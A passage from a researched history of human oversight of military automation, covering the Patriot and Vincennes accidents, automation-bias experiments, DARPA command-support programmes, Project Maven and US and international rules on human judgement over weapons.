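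The Board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also found that the encrypted identification system was very unreliable and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, since many exercises had already shown the problem. In the Tornado case, the machine's failures were therefore the broad criteria and the missing transponder reply. The Patriot crew failed to question the result, but they had no wider picture to compare it with and little training in how to do so. Commanders and trainers were to blame for both gaps, because they had made the crew responsible for a decision without giving them the means to check it.

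Other researchers looked for earlier causes. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied a method that treats safety as dependent on how parts interact, since an accident can occur even when no component has failed. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the risks in both the Vincennes and Patriot cases to procurement, and argues that Patriot's contractors were too disconnected from the soldiers who would use the software. These explanations fit the evidence better than blaming the last person to act, but they make it harder to say which change would have prevented the accident.

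### Ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had identified the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but still leave people the tasks that are too hard to automate, as Licklider had noticed in 1960. The operator's two main duties are then to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

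Monitoring is difficult because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. They also cannot easily check decisions that a computer makes faster, or from more data, than they can. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and operators usually have to intervene when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that future operators would lack the skills that those of her day had gained from years of manual work.

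Later evidence suggests that some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots still scanned instruments and controlled the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and diagnosing faults. This pattern is worrying for air defence, where the physical action is usually a button press and nearly all the skill is mental.

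### Automation bias in the laboratory

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in the 1990s, distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses an event because the machine gave no alert.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simple flight simulation. All of them had to track a target and watch gauges that they knew were completely accurate. Half also had an automated aid that signalled when a gauge needed a response, and they knew it was reliable but not perfect. The aid missed six events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, compared with 59% for students who had it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions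 that the gauges contradicted, and students followed them about 65% of the time.

Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of the students, who were new to their task and less comparable to a missile crew. In a related study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, the pilots who faced a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, even though other instruments showed it was healthy. Many later remembered supporting signs of fire that had never appeared, and these false memories resemble those of the Vincennes crew. Follow-up studies found that adding a second crew member did not reliably reduce the errors. People made fewer errors when the experimenters told them they would have to justify their accuracy. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a later report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces can contribute to the bias even among highly trained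 users.

The Tornado accident fits the pattern of commission errors, although the Patriot crew had no accurate gauge to consult. The Vincennes case does not fit well because the ship's officers trusted their colleagues over the machine's data, so making them more sceptical of computers would have been the wrong response. In both cases, a person accepted a conclusion from a normally reliable source without looking at the evidence.

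### The Navy's experiments on stress

Fogarty's inquiry called for research on stress among crews of ships with complex command systems. In 1990, the Navy began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied displays as well as training.

One product was a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. It graphed each aircraft's recent altitude and speed, so that officers could see when it was climbing. It also listed the evidence for and against each possible identity, ranked the most urgent tracks, and showed which responses were due. Jeffrey Morrison, Richard Kelly and colleagues tested it with eight teams of experienced officers, who worked through simulated peacekeeping missions near a crowded coast. The teams used their normal displays either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they needed fewer conversations to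 clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

The results support using displays that show trends and opposing evidence, though the study tested only eight teams, and none were in combat. More defensive action is an improvement only if the threats are real. The list of evidence addressed the Vincennes problem most directly, because it would have shown the aircraft's climb and civilian route beside the supposed F-14 code.

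The training experiments tried to change how crews worked together. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to recognise signs of stress and respond by sending colleagues the information they needed before they asked for it. In one version, the leader also gave regular short summaries of the situation. The trained teams scored better than they had before the training and better than a control group. Volunteering information reduces the talking that can swamp a team under pressure, but the information can still be wrong, as it was when a petty officer on Vincennes volunteered altitude reports at every opportunity.

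Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson designed training for that second problem. Officers learned to build a story about what an unidentified contact intended, then look for gaps and conflicts in it. An instructor might tell them that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be wrong, and ask them to explain how. In tests, trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and produced more alternative explanations. The method takes time, so the officers also learned to judge whether they could safely delay a decision.

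### Hawley's operators, supervisors and rules

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had been studying Patriot crews since the early 1980s. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994), he identified loss of situation awareness and loss of skill as the two main dangers for operators who become supervisors of automation. He also criticised Patriot's semi-automatic mode nine years before the shootdowns. It kept operators busy with keyboard entries and switches that carried out the machine's decisions, which gave commanders the impression of human control although the operators had little real control.

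Hawley's proposed alternative was to let operators choose which decisions to hand over. His team began building a testbed on an ordinary personal computer, with a simulated air battle based on an existing Army command system. The final version was to include an expert system from NASA holding the rules for identifying, prioritising and engaging targets. It would work as follows:

1. Before a battle, operators would divide the rules between themselves and the expert system, and set the conditions for the machine's share.
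2. During the battle, they would watch how well the defence was working and adjust the conditions, hand over more tasks, or take some back. For instance, they might identify aircraft themselves but let the machine engage those they had declared hostile.
3. Between battles, planners at a higher headquarters would look for repeated failures and write new rules, without waiting for a contractor to change the software.

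In the Tornado case, the second step would have let a crew take back the classification of anti-radiation missiles, and the third would have let planners narrow the criteria for Iraq. But the contract ended for lack of money before the team could add the expert system, so the testbed produced no evidence on how well operators would supervise it.

Hawley himself was cautious about the idea. Operators might lose track of which tasks the machine was doing, and nobody knew whether they would divide the work with it sensibly. He cited a simulated air-defence experiment by Leonard Adelman and colleagues (1993) in which an expert system handled some tracks and directed operators' attention to the rest. Operators with the aid had more time for high-priority cases but handled less critical, though still important, cases worse than operators without it.

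### What supervisors need to learn

Hawley thought the Army trained the crews of automated systems much as it had trained manual operators, only with more complicated equipment. The supervisor's job is different, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the change as one from aiming a weapon at one threat to managing a stock of weapons against many. The report attributes the shootdowns two years earlier to misclassified tracks.

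Hawley recommended training that takes supervisors through every stage from novice to expert, because choosing from a computer's list does not teach them to work out a solution themselves. They therefore need some manual practice, even if they will rarely use it in war, and regular refreshers to keep the skill. They also need to practise planning, monitoring, intervening and correcting the machine's rules, and to know where the machine tends to go wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argued that routine drills could not produce this expertise, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

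The Defense Science Board's recommendation of more operator control is therefore incomplete. Requiring another approval from operators adds delay but little protection if they have no better way to judge the system's classification.

Good training is expensive, and Hawley recognised that the Army might prefer to use decision aids to get acceptable results from less skilled operators. Harder decisions would go to a higher headquarters with more expert staff. This might be a reasonable saving as long as communications work. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only a weak connection to its headquarters, so its crew needed the expertise that this plan would have kept at headquarters.

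### Ten challenges for networked forces

By the mid-2000s, the Pentagon wanted to link sensors, commanders and weapons in what it called *network-centric warfare*. Cummings and colleagues listed ten challenges this would pose for human supervisors, in no order of importance. The table briefly explains each challenge, and its right-hand column is an interpretation of how they apply to the cases above.

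| Challenge | The problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information overload | More data arrive than a person can process | Vincennes's crew struggled to get messages across a crowded voice network |
| Appropriate level of automation | Designers must decide how much to hand over | Patriot's protocol suited mass missile attacks |
| Adaptive automation | Someone must decide when that level changes | Hawley's operators would have changed it themselves |
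| Distributed decisions and team coordination | People in different places have to act on shared information | The Tornado battery could not see the wider air picture |
| Complexity | Operators may not understand the system or situation | Vincennes's displays separated position from altitude |
| Decision biases | People make predictable errors of judgement | Reports changed to fit the story of an attacking F-14 |
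| Attention allocation | Several tasks compete for one person | Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats |
| Monitoring of operators | Supervisors must notice when operators are in difficulty | Nobody checked the petty officer's increasingly agitated reports |
| Trust and reliability | Trust should match how well a system performs | The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software |
| Accountability | Responsibility is unclear when people and machines share a decision | US inquiries found no negligence over Flight 655 or the Tornado |

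Solving one of these challenges can worsen another. Cummings and colleagues showed military personnel two displays for matching missiles to missions. The first listed detailed data and gave users too much work. The second summarised the data graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. This reduced the overload but made the machine's reasoning harder to check, and users felt that they had too little detail to understand the problem fully.

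Adaptive automation might avoid this choice by helping only when a person is overloaded, but overload is hard to detect. One project tried to infer a pilot's mental state from physiological measurements, which were noisy and varied greatly between individuals. A simpler system could increase automation at set points, such as the start of a bombing run. This works if the mission goes to plan, but an operator may need help most when something unexpected happens.

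### The case for leaving it to the machine

The errors that automation prevents are harder to count than the accidents involving it, which receive long investigations. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired back, and its automatic close-range gun was on standby. The memory of Stark weighed on Captain Rogers of the USS Vincennes a year later, when his ship shot down an Iranian airliner. Both were human errors that better use of automation might have prevented. On Vincennes, even a simple alert that the reported altitude contradicted the radar could have helped.

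Patriot also had successes in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite their criticisms, Hawley and colleagues considered automation unavoidable because threats had become too fast and battles too complex for manual control. A missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 45 kilometres in 30 seconds. In that time, a supervisor can perhaps stop an obvious mistake but cannot reconstruct how the computer identified the target.

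This argument is strong for ballistic missiles during a heavy attack, when delay is dangerous and few objects on a similar path are friendly, but much weaker for a single track in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Crews could use a more automatic mode in the first situation and keep more decisions for themselves in the second, but the Board expected future Patriot batteries to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. The software would then have to tell missiles from aircraft before anyone knew which mode was appropriate, and it had failed to tell them apart correctly in 2003.

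## From command-post prototypes to Project Maven, 2000 to 2024

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one track. Officers in an army headquarters usually have longer, but they have to follow dozens or hundreds of units and decide which matter. In the 2000s DARPA funded several programmes to help them, first by gathering and sharing reports and later by trying to predict what the enemy would do next.

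### Agents that fetch and merge reports

DARPA's Control of Agent-Based Systems programme developed software agents that would accept a general request, find the information and solve simple problems for the user. The user would still handle difficult problems, with the agents' help. The goal was to cut the time soldiers spent operating information systems by a factor of ten, according to *Researchers set their sights on artificial intelligence to coordinate battlefield sensors* (Wilson, 2002).

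The programme's manager, Dylan Schmorrow, worried that agents might use up computing resources, communicate badly or create security holes. Researchers at Lockheed Martin added that agents could overload old databases more easily than people and might accidentally release sensitive information. Supervising such agents therefore meant limiting what they could access as well as checking their answers.

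A related DARPA programme built radios that merged reports before passing them on. If a tank drove past 20 sensors on a road and 18 detected it, the software would send one or two reports instead of 18. It also selected what each person received, so a battalion commander might see 1,000 square kilometres and an individual soldier about one. The soldier had to do little except enter what a laser rangefinder was pointing at.

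The programme's manager told Wilson that merging cut the number of sensor reports by 90% on average. That figure measures the reduction in network traffic, not the accuracy of the merged reports. A merged report could hide a second tank, a problem SAGE also had with merged tracks.

### Command Post of the Future

DARPA's developers first imagined Command Post of the Future as a room with large screens and digital sand tables. Senior military advisers rejected the idea of big rooms, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The programme moved to networked workstations, which the Army began using in Iraq in January 2004.

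Each workstation had up to three displays and a headset. Officers put maps, photographs and documents into a shared workspace, where colleagues elsewhere could see and draw on them. Route Fifty's *Army shares virtual data in a commanding way* (2006) describes commanders holding update briefings by logging in and looking at the data other officers had entered. They could also move a slider on a three-dimensional map to rehearse how forces would move over time, according to the U.S. Army's *Command Post of the Future Wins Outstanding US Government Program Award*.

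The software displayed what people had entered, and people did most of the interpretation. Anyone who doubted a symbol on the map could ask the officer who had put it there, which is a simple form of traceability. SpaceNews reported that commanders in Iraq had told the Army the system saved lives because soldiers no longer had to cross dangerous areas to attend meetings. That is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal and concerns travel, so it is little help in judging whether decisions improved.

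### What commanders did with a rich picture

DARPA's Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control programme, which ran from 2004 to 2007, provided a better test. The Army was considering lightly armoured units, equipped with drones, ground sensors and long-range weapons, that would survive by seeing the enemy first. In *Battle of Cognition*, a book on command in information-rich warfare, Kott (2007) asked whether the human mind would be such a force's main weakness.

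*Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) summarises experiments in which American soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles and fought simulated battles against experienced military professionals. Software fused the sensor data into one shared picture. The researchers recorded where the enemy really was, what the sensors had detected, and what the soldiers thought was happening, so they could tell whether the soldiers had lacked information or misread it.

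The difference between what each side could see was a key predictor of who would win. But commanders assessed their information correctly only about 60% of the time. They often dismissed or misinterpreted correct reports, and they overestimated how complete their picture was. They slowed down to gather more information when they overestimated the enemy's strength, and advanced into close contact knowing too little when they underestimated it.

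Commanders lost track of where their sensors had looked. An empty area on a map can mean that no enemy is there or that no sensor has checked. Commanders commonly missed these gaps in coverage, which made ambushes more likely. More than half of all decisions were about acquiring information. Some commanders managed the sensors themselves and delegated other work, so software meant to free their attention gave them a new task.

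Talking to colleagues did not reliably improve a commander's understanding. Of seven episodes of collaboration examined in one experiment, three improved the commander's understanding, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a wrong interpretation. Seven episodes are too few to show how often each outcome occurs in general. Commanders also wrongly assumed that subordinates could see their intentions on the shared screen.

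*Battle Command Teams' Workload*, an Army study from the same period, also describes teams that failed to develop a shared understanding of the situation. The researchers could not tell whether doctrine, training, organisation or the software caused the failure. Agreement was highest at the command level with the least experience.

### RAID: predicting the enemy's next move

If commanders misread a good picture, software might interpret it for them. DARPA tried this between 2004 and 2008 with Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), which predicted the actions of guerrillas fighting infantry in a city. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, argue that game theory alone is not enough to anticipate an opponent, and RAID combined several methods:

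1. One component compared each enemy team's recent behaviour with its past behaviour, and inferred its goals and mood.
2. Another searched through moves and countermoves, somewhat like a chess program. It drew the enemy's likely paths in red and recommended friendly movements in blue.
3. A third looked for deception, weighing what a feint would cost the enemy against what the enemy would gain if it worked.

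The commander set the priorities, looked at the predictions and gave the orders. Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, report two experiments from 2005. The same commander fought each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people. Retired officers and other trained players commanded the enemy and could not tell which support the commander had.

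RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. Ownby and Kott call the results statistically significant, but the evidence that RAID produced a better overall outcome is weak. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would win at least 11 of 18 pairs by chance about 24% of the time. In the second experiment, the difference in average scores was significant at the 81% level, below the usual 95%. There is stronger evidence that RAID did about as well as four people, which was the programme's goal.

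Two conditions also made the task easier than war. The commander and RAID had the position of every enemy team, and the commander had to follow RAID's general recommendations. The second condition ensured that the experiment tested the software, but it left untested whether a commander would notice bad advice. In one game, RAID classified an enemy team beside the friendly force as "cowardly". The commander left that flank without reinforcements and the team never attacked, but a wrong classification could have led to serious losses.

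In later trials, commanders no longer had perfect information. They began with reports on only 20% to 25% of the enemy, and then received whatever their simulated soldiers and sensors could realistically observe. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, explain why they compared RAID's errors with a staff's errors instead of setting a fixed standard of accuracy. A clever enemy or a poor sensor would make any system look bad against a fixed standard, but the staff had to work with the same reports as RAID.

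The measure of accuracy was the radius at which circles drawn around every estimated enemy position contained half of the real positions. A smaller radius meant a better estimate.

| Measure | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average mission score, second 2005 experiment | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Feints detected, out of nine, 2005 | 4 | 3 |
| Radius that 60% of estimates met, later trials | 76 metres or less | 115 metres or less |
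| Share of estimates with a radius of 50 metres or less, later trials | 33.9% | 9.6% |

These figures show a clear advantage in locating hidden teams, but the measure excludes the half of the enemy that the estimate located least accurately. With 20 enemy teams, RAID could score well by placing ten accurately even if an ambush was half a kilometre from any predicted position. Kott and Milks acknowledge that counting 60% of the positions instead of 50% could lead to quite different conclusions.

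RAID had no military experience or intuition, so its lead over the staff implied that they had overlooked something in the reports. Kott and colleagues think the main cause was fixation on familiar patterns. Staff assumed that the enemy would follow known doctrine and discounted evidence that it had changed tactics, much as the crew of USS Vincennes had done. Staffs that conferred more also had a less accurate picture. Kott and colleagues suggest that talking used up their attention, though confusing battles may have given them more to talk about.

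The Army then tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. While on the move, a company commander consulted it through the Army's existing command software about likely ambushes and escape routes. Kott and Milks do not report how accurate RAID was in this test, but they say the Army was adopting it for its intelligence and command systems.

### Deep Green: simulating the plan in advance

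Whereas RAID recommended moves to the commander, Deep Green, a DARPA programme that started in 2008, left the planning to people and simulated the consequences. A commander would propose a course of action, and a component called Blitzkrieg would generate the futures it might lead to. Another component, Crystal Ball, would compare those futures with reports from the battle, estimate which were becoming more likely, and warn the commander when a decision was approaching. Charles River Analytics, one of the contractors, described its part as building "human-centered tools" for commanders.

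Deep Green appealed because staff could prepare for a problem before it arose. But if each side has three options at every decision point, there are nine combinations, and five decision points in a row produce 9⁵ = 59,049 possible futures, most of which the software has to discard. A commander who sees the remaining few may assume that they cover everything the enemy could do, when the enemy's best surprise is probably an option that nobody put into the model. Deep Green had no well-known trial comparable to RAID's, so its value to commanders is unproven.

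### Adding the user to the fusion model

In all these systems, people mostly received the software's output. In 2002, Erik Blasch and Susan Plano added a "user refinement" level to the JDL scheme, which gave people a more active role. At this level, users decide which areas and objects matter, direct the sensors towards them, supply knowledge the sensors lack, and correct the estimate when it is wrong.

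Muller (2006), in *Cognitively-Engineered Multisensor Data Fusion Systems for Military Applications*, complained that researchers were automating target recognition and treating the user as "little more than an afterthought". Muller asked people to think aloud as they compared pictures from different sensors, modelled how they did it, and designed software to combine visible and infrared images in a similar way. Fighter pilots then tried the software in a simulator. Muller thought the results were promising for faster and more accurate identification, but used a looser test of statistical significance than usual.

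Crews of the Army's Apache Longbow helicopter could correct its data fusion software. *Data Fusion for the Apache Longbow* (Jameson, Stoneking and colleagues, 2005) describes how the software merged reports from the helicopter's radar, its other sensors and its teammates. Without this software, a target that two sensors had found appeared twice on the display. The radar also kept detecting wrecks and other objects of no interest. A crew member could "disallow" the track of such an object, and the software would then reject any later report that matched it.

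Most of the sensors did not report how uncertain their measurements were, so the developers asked pilots and engineers for reasonable defaults. Pilots also said they would not trust a radar track after about 30 seconds without a new detection, so the developers made tracks expire after that interval.

The disallow button is useful because it corrects an error at its source, before it spreads to the route planner or a teammate's display. But the crew's mistakes in using the button spread to the same places. If someone disallows a working anti-aircraft vehicle, thinking it is a wreck, the software will keep rejecting the reports that would show the mistake. Each correction also applies to only one track. The 1996 officers had hoped MITCH would learn from its trainers' corrections, but this software does not learn from them how to tell wrecks from working vehicles.

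### Project Maven learns from video

By 2017, neural networks could learn from corrections of this kind, if people supplied enough examples. In April that year Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which became known as Project Maven. Its first job was to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project day to day.

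Developers used supervised learning. Annotators drew boxes around vehicles, people and other objects in frames of drone video and named each one. By the end of 2017 they had labelled more than 150,000 images. Developers trained a detection model until its boxes matched the human ones, then tested it on video not used in training. Once the model was in use, analysts could point out objects it had missed or misnamed, and developers could add those cases to the next round of training.

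The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) describes the resulting division of work, in which the software detects, tags and tracks objects and analysts use the tags to decide where to look. This saves hours of watching empty roads. It also makes missed objects more dangerous than false tags, because analysts can check and reject a false tag but may never look at untagged frames. Psychologists had found this error of omission in the flight simulations of the 1990s.

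The first models performed worse when the drone flew over landscapes unlike those in the training video. Weather later caused similar problems. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. The 18th Airborne Corps estimated in early 2024 that its soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven, with its models at the time, did so about 60% of the time and much less often in snow.

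Switching off the failing algorithm was good supervision, and the soldiers could do it because they could compare the boxes the software drew with the images underneath. They would have found it much harder to notice a similar decline in software that inferred an enemy's intentions.

Outsiders have little evidence of how the models improved. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the team had not formally documented the metrics and procedures it used to monitor its contracts. Probasco notes that the inspectors otherwise praised the monitoring. Google, an early contractor, had already left the project after thousands of its employees protested in 2018 against helping with warfare.

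### From video analysis to targeting

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations, so that an object an analyst found could quickly become a target for a firing unit. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, gave him a place to try this. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's deputy commander, John Cogbill, told MeriTalk (2024) that Scarlet Dragon was at first "just a fires exercise", in which software searched images for possible targets and passed them digitally to a unit that could shoot.

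The Maven Smart System grew out of these exercises. Soldiers used it to work through a sequence:

1. The system collected images and other data from military and commercial sensors, including satellites.
2. Computer-vision models highlighted possible targets.
3. Analysts identified and located them, and the team removed any that were not valid and lawful targets.
4. The team ranked the remaining targets and matched them with weapons.
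5. The request went through the chain of command for approval, and then to the firing unit.
6. Analysts examined the damage and stored their assessment in the same system.

The corps started with simple simulations and progressed to firing live ammunition at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them and collect complaints. Early on, one soldier told Probasco's team that the technology did not work. At least 21 companies took part, and the programme sometimes gave two of them the same task to compare their approaches. Palantir became the main supplier of the interface and the software that moved requests from one person to the next.

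This arrangement came close to what Hawley had wanted for Patriot, because users could get faulty software changed within months. The corps's commanders judged progress by how efficiently it could find and engage targets. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reports that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and less than a minute in later exercises.

### Twenty people and two thousand

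Probasco's best-known finding is that the corps, with the Maven Smart System and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had drawn on more than 2,000 people, and many people considered it the most efficient in American military history.

Even if the comparison is only roughly right, the saving in labour is very large, because staff without the system collected data, matched weapons to targets and requested permission largely by hand. Software that does the copying and forwarding can replace many people without making any difficult judgement.

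The comparison is about efficiency, however, and Probasco gives no rate of wrong identifications for either group. The two head counts also may not cover the same work. The 20 people relied on models trained by others, contractors who maintained the software, and satellites operated by other organisations. The cell in Iraq was fighting a war, in which a mistake could kill civilians or friendly troops, while the corps was exercising against practice targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* took the comparison from Probasco, so it adds no independent confirmation.

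A smaller cell also has fewer people who might object. Some of the 2,000 presumably did clerical work, but people copying coordinates between systems occasionally notice that they are wrong. Nobody has published a test of how many errors the larger staff caught this way, or whether the 20 caught as many.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as to choose one. If 20 people split the decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each, enough to press a button but not to open the images and reports behind a recommendation. The hourly rate was still only a goal in 2024, though the software has since spread to every US combatant command, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in Tech Policy Press'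 *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

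## Rules on human control of weapons and the gap around decision support, 2012 to 2024

Officials, lawyers and campaigners have argued over what a person's approval of an attack has to involve. The argument began with weapons that could choose targets on their own, and most of the resulting rules concern those weapons. The rules largely don't cover software like the Maven Smart System, which proposes a target and waits for a person to approve it.

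### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon set out its policy in November 2012 in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Paul Scharre, who later wrote about the Patriot accidents, led the group that drafted it. The first major revision came in January 2023, as Scharre notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the original scheme, which classifies a weapon by what its operator does, however simple or sophisticated its software:

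- An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes supervised systems, which an operator can stop.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A specific group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too general to count. An operator who fires a missile at a column of tanks has therefore selected the target. If the operator instead sends the missile to search a valley for tanks of a given model, the missile selects the target.

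An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or intended targets requires a new review.

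Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review and go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as a missile that homes in on a target the operator chose
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which the Pentagon added to the list in 2023
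- weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment

The exemption for supervised weapons covers only those that target equipment, including missiles and aircraft. A new weapon that worked like Patriot would therefore skip the senior review, even though Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A supervised weapon that selected people as targets would need the review, but the directive does not ban it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), news reports have often wrongly claimed that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

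The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the Pentagon excluded legal review from the waiver. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exclusion, although another paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver, and to explain any change to the directive within 30 days.

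### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Every weapon under the directive, including those that skip the senior review, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association complained that the 2023 version again left this phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities. The Congressional Research Service interprets the phrase as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily manual control. Its later note (2026) adds that the weapon need not have a human in the loop. A commander who switches on a base's missile defences for the night, knowing what they will fire at, could meet the standard without approving individual shots.

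The Department of Defense's other requirements are more concrete. Weapons must be designed with an interface that trained operators can readily understand, such as one that shows which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. Operators must be able to see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The technology and its data sources should be transparent to the relevant staff, who should be able to audit and explain them. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator for further input.

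Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after software changes. In 2012 the Pentagon wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. In 2023 it wrote instead that they would provide "sufficient confidence" of this, which is more accurate about what tests can do but also easier to satisfy. It added that minimising failures does not mean getting risk as low as possible by never engaging targets.

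The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement, and must periodically review whether operators and commanders understand the system's limits. Hawley had wanted something similar for Patriot. A serious certification process should have exposed the gaps in the training of the crew that shot down the Tornado.

The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum error rate and no amount of evidence that an operator must see. The services and the officials who review the weapon decide these. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers, but imposed no major new limits. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

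### Meaningful human control

The main rival standard came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons for legality. The group called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) also proposed that international law require *meaningful human control* over every individual attack.

Governments took up the phrase quickly. In May 2014, delegations from 87 countries met in Geneva for the first talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks.

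The word "meaningful" was there to exclude token approval. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer. The group's fuller account, published by Article 36 (2016), has four elements:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting.
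3. A person exercises judgement in time, and can still intervene.
4. Somebody is accountable for the result.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) said that a supervisor needs enough time to intervene and a working means of doing so, such as a communications link. But it warned that supervision would not solve every problem, because of automation bias, operators' poor awareness of the situation, and the "moral buffer", the sense of distance from an act that a machine can give its user. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) saw two practical problems: securing good human involvement through training and design and, more important in their view, deciding which powers to reserve for people.

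The phrase is itself ambiguous about what the person controls. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were using it to mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over individual attacks. A captain who switches a ship's automatic gun on and off controls the system but may not control individual bursts. Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted people to control both the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, and argued that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this.

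Article 36 also suggested defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate without the necessary human control. This would help negotiators avoid a long technical argument about autonomy, but they would instead have to argue about what human control is necessary.

### Why the United States preferred "judgment"

In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, American diplomats rejected "human control" as the standard. They called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons and situations, and sometimes between functions of the same weapon. For example, Phalanx, a ship's automatic gun, hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. They also argued that new international standards might be obsolete soon after states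 agreed on them.

They argued that having control over a weapon is different from exercising judgement about its use. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon, yet exercise little or no judgement if he or she only presses a button "reflexively" to approve the strikes it recommends. Taking control away can also serve a person's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, as the pilot would presumably want, then returns control.

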